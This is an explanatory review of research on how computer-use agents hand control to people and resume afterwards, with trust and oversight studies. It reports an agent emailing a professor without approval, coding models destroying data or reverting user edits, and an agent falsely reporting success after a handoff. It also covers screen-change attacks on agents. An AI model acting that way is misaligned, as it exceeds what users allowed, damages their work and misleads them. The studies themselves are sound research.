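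In a sample of Claude Code's stops, Anthropic found that the agent stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to clarify a vague request in 13%, to ask for missing credentials or access in 12% and to seek approval in 11%. Only the requests for credentials or access closely resemble a login handoff. Users most often interrupted to supply technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and in 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves. Claude classified the reasons for both its own stops and the users' interruptions.

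Experienced users let Claude act without approval in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users, yet they also interrupted it more. Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch for problems. That is plausible, but they may also be giving Claude harder tasks, and people who disliked the product probably left before they became experienced.

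Letting an agent run and correcting it afterwards is safer for programmers, who can test code and restore an earlier version, than for Mara, who can't test a non-refundable ticket before she buys it. Interruption rates for coding agents are therefore a poor guide to how often her agent should stop.

### Was the intervention needed?

When a CowPilot user rejects a step, the agent's attempt ends there, so the recording doesn't show whether the agent would have corrected itself one click later or ordered the wrong item. A model trained on the recording learns that the person stepped in, even if they didn't need to.

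A session without an intervention is also hard to interpret, because people don't step in over a choice they never knew they had, as the field study behind Morae showed. Coding logs have a similar gap. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 coding sessions, some from SWE-chat, for problems that developers complained about or corrected in the conversation. The study couldn't count cases where a developer threw the agent's code away or fixed it by hand without saying so in the conversation.

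Using a model to find the problems can also produce false positives. In Tang and colleagues' first pass, a language model flagged 29,896 possible problems, and a second check rejected almost half of them. In some of the rejected cases, the agent had departed from the model's standard of good behaviour but the developer hadn't objected. The conversation showed a resolution for only 9.3% of the 16,118 problems that remained.

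Researchers could test whether an intervention was needed by copying the session at the moment the person stepped in and letting the agent continue in the copy. They would have to use a test website, because on a real one the agent might buy a second ticket. To test timing, they could run a separate experiment in which the agent asks the same question at a randomly chosen step. If people who were asked about the refundable train before the search got the ticket they wanted more often than people who were asked at the payment page, asking earlier would be better, even if nobody in the recordings had stepped in at that point.

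## How an agent resumes after someone else has acted

An agent that regains control may undo what the person just did. To continue correctly, it has to find out what happened while it wasn't in control.

Suppose Mara has chosen the refundable 8:40 on Friday 16 October, and the agent hands her the browser so she can log in. She enters her password, but she also changes the journey date to Saturday 17 October, which raises the fare from £38 to £46. Then she hands control back.

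### The hand-back, step by step

1. Mara signals that she has finished, by pressing a button or sending a message.
2. The application gives the agent control of the mouse and keyboard again, and discards any clicks the agent had planned before the handoff.
3. The application takes a new screenshot.
4. The agent compares the page with the last one it saw. Mara is now logged in, the date is the 17th and the fare is £46.
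5. The agent works out why each of these changed. It expected the login, but not the new date.
6. It revises its plan. If Mara wants to travel on Saturday, the agent has to search again, because it looked for the cheapest train on Friday.
7. It continues, or asks her a question.

The screenshot has to show the page the agent is working in. *OpenGCUA* points out that an agent working in a background tab may capture an unrelated login page if it screenshots the whole desktop. If Mara has just opened her email to look for a code, the agent could capture her inbox.

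Even the right screenshot can go out of date while the model is thinking. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026), which studies attacks that change the screen between a screenshot and the click based on it, measured an average gap of 6.51 seconds between the two with Claude Opus 4.6 on ten desktop tasks. In that time, Mara could hand back control, notice a mistake and correct it, and the agent would then click based on the old page.

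*Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) describes a check for this problem. Just before the agent acts, the system compares the screenshot the agent used with the current screen, including close-ups of the point where the agent is about to click. If the screen has changed, the system can cancel the action and tell the agent why. The agent keeps what it read on the old screen. The close-ups alone wouldn't protect Mara, because the Continue button looks the same whichever date is at the top of the page.

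Most tests of agents don't reveal such errors because, as *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) notes, they treat the interface as if it waits for the agent. Before the agent acts on a decision, the paper's system, Chronotope, updates the outdated parts and keeps the rest.

*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes a stricter solution for several agents working on the same files. Each file has a version number, and an agent editing a file must state which version it read. If the file has changed since, the system rejects the edit and returns the new text, the differences, and a list of other files that have changed since the agent read them. A booking agent could use a similar list, because when the date changes, everything it noted about fares, seats and ticket conditions may be wrong too.

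### An error or a new wish

Mara may have changed the date because her plans changed. She may also have looked up Saturday's fares out of curiosity and forgotten to switch back, or the railway's site may have reset the date when she logged in. The page looks the same in all three cases.

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 90% chance that the user wants Saturday, and that she would lose 20 minutes if it booked the wrong day. The expected loss is 0.1 × 20 = 2 minutes if the agent keeps Saturday without asking, and 18 minutes if it restores Friday. If she can answer a question in 0.3 minutes, the agent should ask unless it is more than 98.5% sure which day she wants.

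Asking now should interrupt Mara less, because she has just pressed the button and is probably still looking at the page. If the agent waits until the payment page to ask, she may have gone back to her report. If an interruption takes 1.5 minutes, as assumed earlier, the agent should ask only if it is less than 92.5% sure.

The question should include what changed: "The date is now Saturday 17 October instead of Friday, and the fare is £46 instead of £38. Shall I look for the cheapest train on Saturday?"

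Some changes have nothing to do with the agent's task. If Mara also adds a railcard to her account, the agent should leave it there, though it might check whether the card lowers the fare. An agent needs to distinguish changes it should build on from separate work it should only preserve. Son and colleagues, who studied designers sharing a canvas with an agent, leave this as an open problem.

### What the agent learns in three designs

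CowPilot, Magentic-UI and a private takeover give the agent different information about what the user did.

| | Agent receives every action | User tells the agent | Agent sees only the resulting page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | CowPilot | Magentic-UI | A takeover without screenshots |
| What it learns about the date | Mara opened the calendar and picked the 17th | Whatever she mentions, perhaps including her reason | The date is now the 17th |
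| What it may not know | Why she did it | Anything she forgets to mention | Who changed the date, and why |
| Main weakness | Secrets can enter the record | Mara has extra work to do | The agent has to guess |

*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* used CowPilot to record who took each action and when, along with a snapshot of the page. With such a history, the agent could rule out a reset by the website, but it couldn't tell whether Mara wanted to travel on Saturday or was only comparing fares.

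Magentic-UI (Mozannar et al.) lets the user take over the browser at any time. The interface then shows a notice that the user is in control and should tell the agent about any changes. When the user sends a message to resume the task, the lead agent assesses whether the current step is complete and whether a new plan is needed. Suppose a user takes over to log in and decides to go on Saturday instead of Friday. The message "Logged in, and I'm going on Saturday instead" gives the agent the information it needs to replan. If the user writes only "done", the agent may mark the login as complete and continue with the plan for Friday.

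A product can keep a takeover private and then ask the user to report what they did. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) describes how Operator, which took no screenshots during a takeover, asked users afterwards to record the changes they had made. A user who has just typed a password may think there is little to report, and Mara might not think of the date as something she changed "during the login".

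The video-editing program in *Cassette-Editor* (2026) takes a more cautious approach. The user can't edit while an agent has the right to change the project, but can when the agent's run pauses. If the user edits during the pause, that run can't continue, so the agent can't carry out an outdated plan. This would be a poor rule for logins, because every login changes the page and would therefore end the run.

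### Secrecy and continuity

A private takeover protects Mara's password by hiding everything she does, including her change of date. Sending the agent every action would show it the new date but might also expose the password. The application can reduce this problem by hiding only the secret parts. To continue, the agent needs confirmation that Mara filled in the password field and that the site accepted the password, but it doesn't need the password itself.

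*PrivWeb* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes an add-on that masks private information on web pages before an agent uses it. A language model running on the user's computer looks for the private items. The add-on hides less sensitive items by default and lists them in a side panel, where the user can change the setting. For highly sensitive items, it pauses the agent until the user allows or denies access.

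Fourteen people tried PrivWeb and two simpler versions, one with notifications but no controls and one with neither. With PrivWeb, they perceived less risk to their privacy, were more satisfied and reported no extra mental effort. But perceived risk can fall even if secrets still get through. In a technical test, detection accuracy averaged 75.4%. It was 100% for addresses, locations, demographic details and health information, so it must have been below the average for some other kinds of information. Detection is therefore too unreliable to be the only protection for a password.

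The application could mask every password field, since websites normally mark these in the page's code, and use a model only to find less predictable items such as one-time codes. Masking can also hide too much. If it covers the passenger's name, the agent can't see that Mara has mistakenly booked the ticket for her sister.

The application could also compare the pages itself and give the agent only a list of differences, such as "logged in; date changed from 16 to 17 October; fare changed from £38 to £46". The agent would learn what changed without seeing the screen during the login. *PrivWeb* tested masking while an agent works, not after a person hands back control, so it is unclear how well either method would help an agent resume.

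### When one agent takes over from another

No experiment with people appears to have tested the hand-back on its own, by keeping the person's actions the same and varying only what the agent learns about those actions. In the closest controlled tests, one AI agent continues another's work.

KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, had an agent based on the model Qwen start 75 programming tasks, each of which asked it to fix a problem in existing software. They interrupted it after its first change to the code, after its first test result, and after its first change following a failed test, where the run contained one. This gave them 181 half-finished tasks. Three models then continued each task from the same files, with one of four kinds of information about the earlier work:

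- nothing except the files;
- the raw trace, a complete log of the first agent's messages, actions and results;
- a summary in ordinary prose;
- structured notes with fixed headings, such as what had changed, what was uncertain and what needed checking.

The researchers counted events, which include both the agent's actions and the results it received.

| Information received | Median events: Qwen | Gemma | Devstral | Tasks solved: Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
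|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 99 | 49 | 175 | 46.4% | 42.5% | 34.3% |
| Raw trace | 41 | 21 | 73 | 52.5% | 49.2% | 49.2% |
| Summary | 53 | 33 | 123 | 51.4% | 44.2% | 43.6% |
| Structured notes | 55 | 39 | 125 | 50.8% | 43.6% | 44.8% |

Giving the new agent the first agent's raw trace cut the median number of events by 57 to 59%, and giving it notes or summaries cut the median by 20 to 46%. Without any of these, the new agent had to inspect files and repeat tests to find out what the first one had already learned. The share of tasks solved rose less, by 6 to 15 percentage points with the raw trace. With notes or summaries, the increase was statistically reliable only for Devstral.

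The four conditions resemble designs for handing control back to an agent. An agent that gets only the files is like one resuming after a private takeover. The raw trace resembles CowPilot's history, and the notes resemble a message from the user. The raw trace did best, but it made the first prompt about nine times as long as it was with the notes. The extra length matters less after a login, which takes only a few steps.

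*Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 1,039 tasks. In 300 of them, the model had to find the code relevant to a problem. In the other 739, it had to continue a conversation, an online order or a report on unfinished programming work. The model received either the last part of the earlier record word for word or a "structured state" of the same length that listed facts, decisions, completed actions and remaining work.

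Structured state helped all six models find relevant code, especially when the earlier agent had seen it long before the handoff. It also raised the average score on the continuation tasks for five of the six. GPT-5.4, for example, met every requirement in 44.7% of those tasks with the recent record, 52.1% with structured state, and 57.9% with the complete history.

These results are weak support for a particular format, because the advantage disappeared when Li and colleagues also required the reported order status to match. With that check added, the share of tasks that met every requirement was lower with structured state for five of the six models, although only one of those decreases was statistically reliable.

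GPT-5.4 also met every requirement 85.3% of the time when the researchers gave it the correct current state directly. When it had the complete history, which contained the same facts, it often failed to work out what was still true. An agent given a log of everything Mara did could likewise miss that the Friday date no longer applies.

### Why a person may be harder to follow

An agent that takes over from another agent often gets a record of the first agent's reasoning. When it resumes after a person, it doesn't get the reasons for the person's clicks unless the person explains them, and after a private takeover it can't see the clicks either. Some of the notes in the coding experiment were also written by a model that had the complete event log, while a message from Mara would depend on what she remembered and bothered to type.

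An agent also has to treat a person's changes differently from an earlier agent's work. KC and Budathoki told the new agents to treat the handoff notes as historical evidence and check them, and the agents could discard any of the earlier work if they found a better solution. But Mara's agent shouldn't discard her choice of Saturday just because it finds a cheaper ticket on Friday.

But people in CowCorpus took only a step or two per task on average, so an agent has much less to rediscover than in the coding tests. It also knows its own plan and what the page looked like before. The percentages from those tests therefore can't be used to estimate how much effort a log of Mara's actions would save. The finding that it's often impossible to tell from the result alone how someone reached it is more likely to apply.

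*SWE-Touch* (2026) tests a situation closer to a person changing the agent's work. While a coding agent was fixing a problem, a simulated user edited the relevant code in a way that conflicted with the task. Across nine models, the share of problems solved fell by an average of 7.7 percentage points. Some agents kept the conflicting edit, while others recognised the conflict but replaced the edit with something incorrect or incomplete. Control tests suggest that agents had trouble reconciling the conflict, not just noticing that someone had edited the files.

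### Paying twice

Suppose Mara pays for the ticket during a takeover, presses the Back button and returns control to the agent on a page that still has a Pay button. If the agent sees only that page, it could buy a second ticket.

*Do Not Restart* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example, in which an agent has paid an invoice but hasn't sent the receipt when another model takes over. The new model would pay twice if it started again, and nobody would get the receipt if it declared the task complete. The paper's method lists what is fixed and what remains before the new model proposes anything. The model then has to submit a plan for all the remaining work. Software checks the whole plan against the list before allowing any changes, and accepts a step as complete only when the service returns evidence of it.

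They tested handoffs from GPT-5.4-mini to GPT-5.5 on five sets of tasks:

| How the stronger model took over | Average score |
|---|---|
| Directly | 58.9% |
| With the list | 62.1% |
| With the list and a complete plan | 65.4% |
| With the list, a complete plan and a check before acting | 70.8% |

GPT-5.5 scored 69.6% when it did the tasks from the beginning, so the full method removed the disadvantage of taking over halfway. In an audit, however, the list omitted six of the 68 changes that the new model still had to make, and two of those omissions led the agent to report success wrongly.

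An agent may repeat an action even when a written record shows that it has been done. Li and colleagues examined 19 order tasks in which the agent had already updated the delivery address and the handoff information recorded this. In 2 of 114 runs with structured state, the model updated the address again. Both were on the same task, which is too little to show how often this happens, but blocking a second payment outright would be safer than relying on a note that the first was made.

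Deng and colleagues' method relies on receipts from software tools, which a browser agent may not have. After a takeover on a payment page, Mara's agent should therefore check her bookings first. If it finds none, the site may just be slow, so the agent should ask her before it presses Pay.

### Overwriting a choice or starting too soon

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company's earlier coding models were more likely to attempt actions that destroyed data when they came across the user's edits. OpenAI trained the new model with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded it for not reverting them. It also instructed the model to clarify conflicts with the user before continuing. Both measures are needed, because an agent that only learns to leave edits alone will also preserve the user's mistakes.

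Agents may avoid overwriting someone else's edit by rereading the file first. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) examined three coding tools and found that only Claude Code's own editing function rejected a change if the file had been modified since the agent last read it. Yet in all 99 valid runs with real models, the other edit survived because the model reread the file or added to the end of it. Keeping an edit is easier than deciding what to do when one contradicts the task, as the simulated users' conflicting changes showed.

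An agent can also resume before the person has finished. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* has the agent wait up to 10 seconds for the screen to settle after an action. That works while a page loads, but the screen also stays unchanged while Mara looks for her phone to read the bank's code. If the application takes a still screen or an idle mouse to mean that she has finished, the agent may reload the page and invalidate the code. Having Mara press a button to return control avoids this, though the task will stall if she forgets. The application could remind her after a while, without taking control.

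When the agent regains control, it could answer a few questions before it acts. *LEASH* (2026), which transfers desktop tasks from a weaker agent to a stronger one, includes such a checkpoint. In at most 60 words, the agent states where the task stands, what its recent actions actually did, and whether its approach can still work. When a user hands control back, the application could also ask the agent what the user changed.

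### Learning from takeovers

An agent can also learn from a takeover what to do differently next time. Robotics researchers have developed this idea furthest. *UniIntervene++* (2026) traces it through several systems, including HG-DAgger, in which the human supervisor decides when to take control, and Sirius, which uses takeovers as examples of correct behaviour and as evidence of how much people trust the robot.

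Treating every takeover as a correct example is risky. *Q-OIL* (2026) analysed about 40,000 steps that people took while correcting a learning system, and found these corrections were worse than comparable demonstrations given outside a takeover. People also followed strategies that didn't fit what the system was doing. The paper therefore uses corrections as loose guidance on what to try, not as actions to copy.

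What an agent should learn from a correction depends on the reason for it. If Mara changes a booking from Friday to Saturday because a friend has moved a party, an agent that copies her action might start booking Saturdays. The agent should learn to check dates if she made the change because it misread her request. *OopsieRecover* (2026) asks people who correct a robot to state what the correction means and what type it is, and keeps the steps just before the takeover as evidence of what went wrong. A browser agent could ask Mara for a reason too, but she might find a form after every takeover more annoying than the original mistake.

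*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, recommends recording the robot's own work, the human intervention and the resumed work separately, along with what triggered the takeover. It also counts a completed task as assisted if a human intervened, even if the robot finished it alone. Without this distinction, a browser agent could get full credit for a booking in which Mara had corrected the date.

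## Interviews and questionnaires on control and trust

A user may dislike how an agent shares control even when it stops at the right step and resumes correctly. Researchers study this with interviews and rating scales, usually after people have used an agent for about an hour. The answers show what bothers people, but not how they would act when they have work to finish.

### Which controls people want

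*Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports what 20 people thought of the controls in the scheme by Liang and colleagues after testing it. All 20 worked for one large technology company and had at least seen or read about computer-use agents. Half of them booked holiday homes and half shopped online. A researcher secretly played the agent, and in some tasks got stuck or chose the wrong option on purpose. Other tasks involved a payment or a chat with customer service.

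| Control | What participants did or said |
|---|---|
| Stop or pause | Many pressed the button when the agent was wrong or stuck, usually to give it a new instruction |
| Take over | Some imagined doing a step themselves and then pressing "I'm done", with an obvious sign of who was in control |
| Demonstrate | The paper reports no views on it |
| Return to an earlier step | Some wanted to go back without starting again, and to see which paths the agent hadn't taken |

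The stop button was the only control in the test, so participants' comments on the other controls are about features they imagined. One participant pointed out that a stop button is useless to someone who isn't watching.

For routine steps, some participants wanted the agent to make a sensible assumption and carry on. Others, especially when exploring, wanted to choose for themselves, and one worried about never learning that another product existed. A few suggested that the agent could detect whether the user was watching, ask more questions if so, and otherwise decide alone and report back later.

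Participants agreed more about risky steps. They consistently wanted the agent to ask before doing anything irreversible, and to return control before it contacted another person, even if the user was away. On payments, one participant expected people to stop worrying about small food orders once the agent had got a few right. Another wanted the agent to log in, add the payment method and stop only before the last click. Current products often stop at the login.

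Participants considered more than risk. One wanted to go step by step through registering a bus card because he had never done it before, even though he called the task low-stakes. A rule based only on the severity of a possible error would not account for his inexperience.

The paper doesn't count how many people held each view, and employees of a technology company may be unusually comfortable with agents. In interviews for *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing* (2025), people who already use agents described similar habits. They step in at risky moments and insist on confirming sensitive tasks. Some also give the agent false or blank personal data, which protects these users without a handoff.

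### An email sent without asking

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science undergraduates do five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files and send messages. In one task, the agent emailed a professor without showing the student the message first.

| Task | Trust, from 1 to 5 | Wanted the agent to ask first, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
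| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internships | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan two days | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without asking. One had told it to send the email but still expected it to pause. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", in which the user accepts the work but wishes the agent hadn't acted without permission.

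The drop in trust may be partly because students rated the email task as the least successful, at 3.70 compared with at least 4.30 for the others. Their wish for approval, which was far stronger in the email task than in any other, is harder to explain by low success ratings.

The researchers also suggest that irreversibility and visibility to other people affect trust more than high stakes do, because trust stayed high when the agent checked an important assignment. But in that task the agent only identified the right file, and the student would still have had to submit it. A fairer test would have the agent submit the assignment itself. The study had no version in which OpenClaw asked first, so it can't show how much trust asking would have preserved.

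### Help without giving up the task

Some people want to keep control and use the agent only briefly. In *Are We There Yet?*, Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026) gave eight blind people an agent to use on their own Windows computers for three weeks, then interviewed them. The participants gave the agent 1,258 commands in 12 desktop programs, including Word and Excel. The agent, which ran on GPT-5, completed 52.5% of the commands and partly completed another 34%, finishing about two-thirds of the necessary steps on average.

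Participants who got stuck often wanted an explanation instead of a finished task. One wanted to hear "where I am, what options are available, and what I should do next." Another wanted to learn the steps well enough to do them alone next time. For actions that were hard to undo, such as deleting content or changing settings, participants wanted the agent to explain its plan and let them approve, change or stop it.

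Some participants never gave the agent banking tasks, passwords or personal documents. After the agent repeatedly failed at advanced formatting in Word, some didn't try similar edits in OneNote. The 52.5% therefore covers only tasks that people were still willing to give it.

A visual takeover interface can leave screen reader users unable to take control. A screen reader speaks a page's contents or sends them to a braille display, largely one item at a time, and the user navigates with the keyboard. Many agents are instead designed for users who can follow screenshots and a moving pointer. If a takeover shows only images of a remote browser, as Operator's did for participants in the Morae study, the screen reader has no text or buttons to read.

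A real page solves only part of the problem. An outline around the date wouldn't help Mara if she used a screen reader, and she might have to search the whole page to find the empty card field and whatever the agent had filled in. The application could instead read out the date, train and price, then move the keyboard focus to the card field. Kodandaram and colleagues studied desktop programs, so how well this would work on a booking site is unknown.

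### Overseeing an agent on manipulative websites

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested whether a person watching an agent protects it from dark patterns, which are designs that steer people into choices against their interests. A common one is a ticked box that shares the customer's data unless they untick it. The researchers built 16 websites with one dark pattern each. Twenty-two people each did eight tasks alone and oversaw Operator on the other eight. They oversaw it by watching recordings, which they could pause, let run to show approval, or skip to show disagreement, but they couldn't take over the task.

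Averaged across the 16 tasks, people avoided the dark pattern 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when overseeing Operator. The paper states that oversight helped in 14 tasks, but its table shows an improvement in ten, no difference in four and a worse result in two. About ten to twelve people did each task in each condition, so one person could change a task's avoidance rate by eight to ten percentage points.

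Much of the gain may come from Operator itself. In an earlier test without overseers, it avoided 11 of the dark patterns and stopped to ask the user at the other five. Overseers avoided those 11 about 98% of the time, but the other five only 54%.

| Where Operator had stopped to ask | Avoided alone | Avoided when overseeing |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful setting already selected | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
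| Pressure to disclose personal data | 25% | 50% |
| Important information disguised | 20% | 33% |
| Optional registration that looks compulsory | 40% | 25% |

If the recordings included the same stops, people often approved the wrong thing even when the agent had paused in the right place. Some of the successes are also less useful than they look. Participants often escaped a dark pattern they hadn't noticed because they ended the task when Operator did something unexpected, which would leave Mara without a ticket.

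The researchers name three drawbacks of overseeing the agent, the first of which is narrowed attention. People looked at the item Operator had selected and ignored the rest of the page. One participant accepted its choice of bin bags, then saw on returning to the site that they might be too small. People said they had noticed no dark pattern in 66% of the tasks they oversaw and 59% of those they did alone, a small difference.

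Participants also reported a heavier mental load and less sense of control. Several were frustrated when Operator chose among reasonable options without consulting them, and one wanted it to present the top three. Some of that frustration may come from the experiment, because participants were watching a recording and couldn't take control.

### Why a split screen is hard to follow

The overseers saw Operator's written plan in one panel and the website in another. Eight of the 22 said they switched back and forth between the two and often missed actions because the page changed quickly. Thirteen had to guess why Operator had made a choice, for example whether it had picked a product because it was the cheapest.

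To check a step on such a screen, Mara has to read what the agent intends to do, remember it, and find the matching part of the page. While she reads "Choosing the travel date", the agent may open the calendar, click Saturday and close it, so the page shows fares by the time she looks at it. If she watches the page instead, she misses any explanation in the text.

Tang and colleagues recommend putting the agent's reasons and highlights on the page itself. That would save users from matching two panels, but the experiment didn't test this design. Its evidence about mental load also comes only from what participants said. Having the agent stop at the review page would also help, because nothing would move while Mara read.

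### Trust, delegation and reliance

A questionnaire measures stated trust. Mara could rate her trust in the agent six out of seven and still refuse to let it use her card, which would show a low willingness to delegate. Appropriate reliance means accepting the agent's work when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Mara would fail at this if she approved a mistaken Saturday ticket without reading it, regardless of her trust rating.

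Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, measured stated trust and reliance in an experiment with 180 people and a chat assistant. The assistant asked half of them two questions about their preferences before it gave a recommendation, and gave the other half a recommendation straight away. Each person saw three recommendations on matters such as a trip or a car purchase, and two of them broke a requirement that the person could check in the written instructions.

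People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood, but their general trust in the assistant was no different. They also spent less time checking, asked for fewer changes and accepted more recommendations unchanged, including wrong ones. A trust questionnaire alone would not have shown this change in behaviour.

They were especially likely to accept an error in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about. In one scenario, a new door lock had to be installed within a week, and the assistant asked whether the person wanted to fit it themselves. The assistant's answer could follow that preference and still miss the deadline. Similarly, Mara might check her ticket less carefully after the agent has asked whether she wants a refundable one.

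The questions also let the assistant tailor its answers, so people had some reason to be more accepting. But both groups received the same number of errors, so the tailoring doesn't justify the ones they let through. Their habits didn't seem to protect them, even though 143 of the 180 said they always or often compared options and checked details when working with AI. The experiment involved no browser and no real purchases, so the effect may be weaker when people spend their own money.

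Confidence can mislead in the same way. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new interface for checking a computer-use agent's work. Compared with the control interface, the new interface raised people's confidence most when they mistook a wrong answer for a correct one. People using Sidekick, by contrast, left fewer errors in the spreadsheet but did not trust the agent more.

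Users' stated trust also depends on factors other than handoffs. In Zhang and colleagues' PrivWeb interviews, participants said they trusted the agent more when they could block its access to private data, but that learning about access they couldn't control was worse than not knowing. The biggest influence on overall trust was whether the agent completed its tasks.

### Do frequent requests reassure or annoy?

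A request can reassure people because it shows that the agent recognises a risk. One participant interviewed by Cheng and colleagues said they would have more confidence in the agent if it asked before spending money. After the email task, 15 of the 20 students working with OpenClaw wanted better previews and 13 wanted stronger confirmation prompts. These are stated preferences from students who had just seen what happened without a prompt. The experiment by Zheng and colleagues is stronger evidence that questions make people feel understood, but it tested only two questions per task and found no gain in trust.

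Frequent requests to check an agent's work can also annoy users. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), seven of eight participants disliked confirming the work only at the end, but one of them said they would rather do the task themselves than check every step. Participants accepted fewer checks when the agent was accurate.

Some users turn off approval prompts entirely because they get too many, which removes a safeguard. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without approval, in some cases to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the action would do to the files, so the user couldn't make an informed choice. These reports can't show how many users turn approvals off.

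Both readings therefore have some support, but at different request frequencies. The evidence that requests reassure users comes mostly from ratings and interviews about a few well-placed requests, while the evidence that they annoy users includes how people behaved after a great many.

No published experiment appears to have measured trust in a browser agent just before and just after it asks for help, as researchers have done with automated cars. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) includes a questionnaire on how trust changes over a longer period. Participants read logs of an agent's simulated week and rate their trust after days 2, 4 and 7. In one log the agent keeps making suggestions although the user has told it to act, and in another it keeps acting although the user wanted to approve first. The tasks turn out correctly in every log, so differences in trust can't come from mistakes.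 But participants only read about the agent's interruptions, so they don't lose their train of thought as an interrupted user would.
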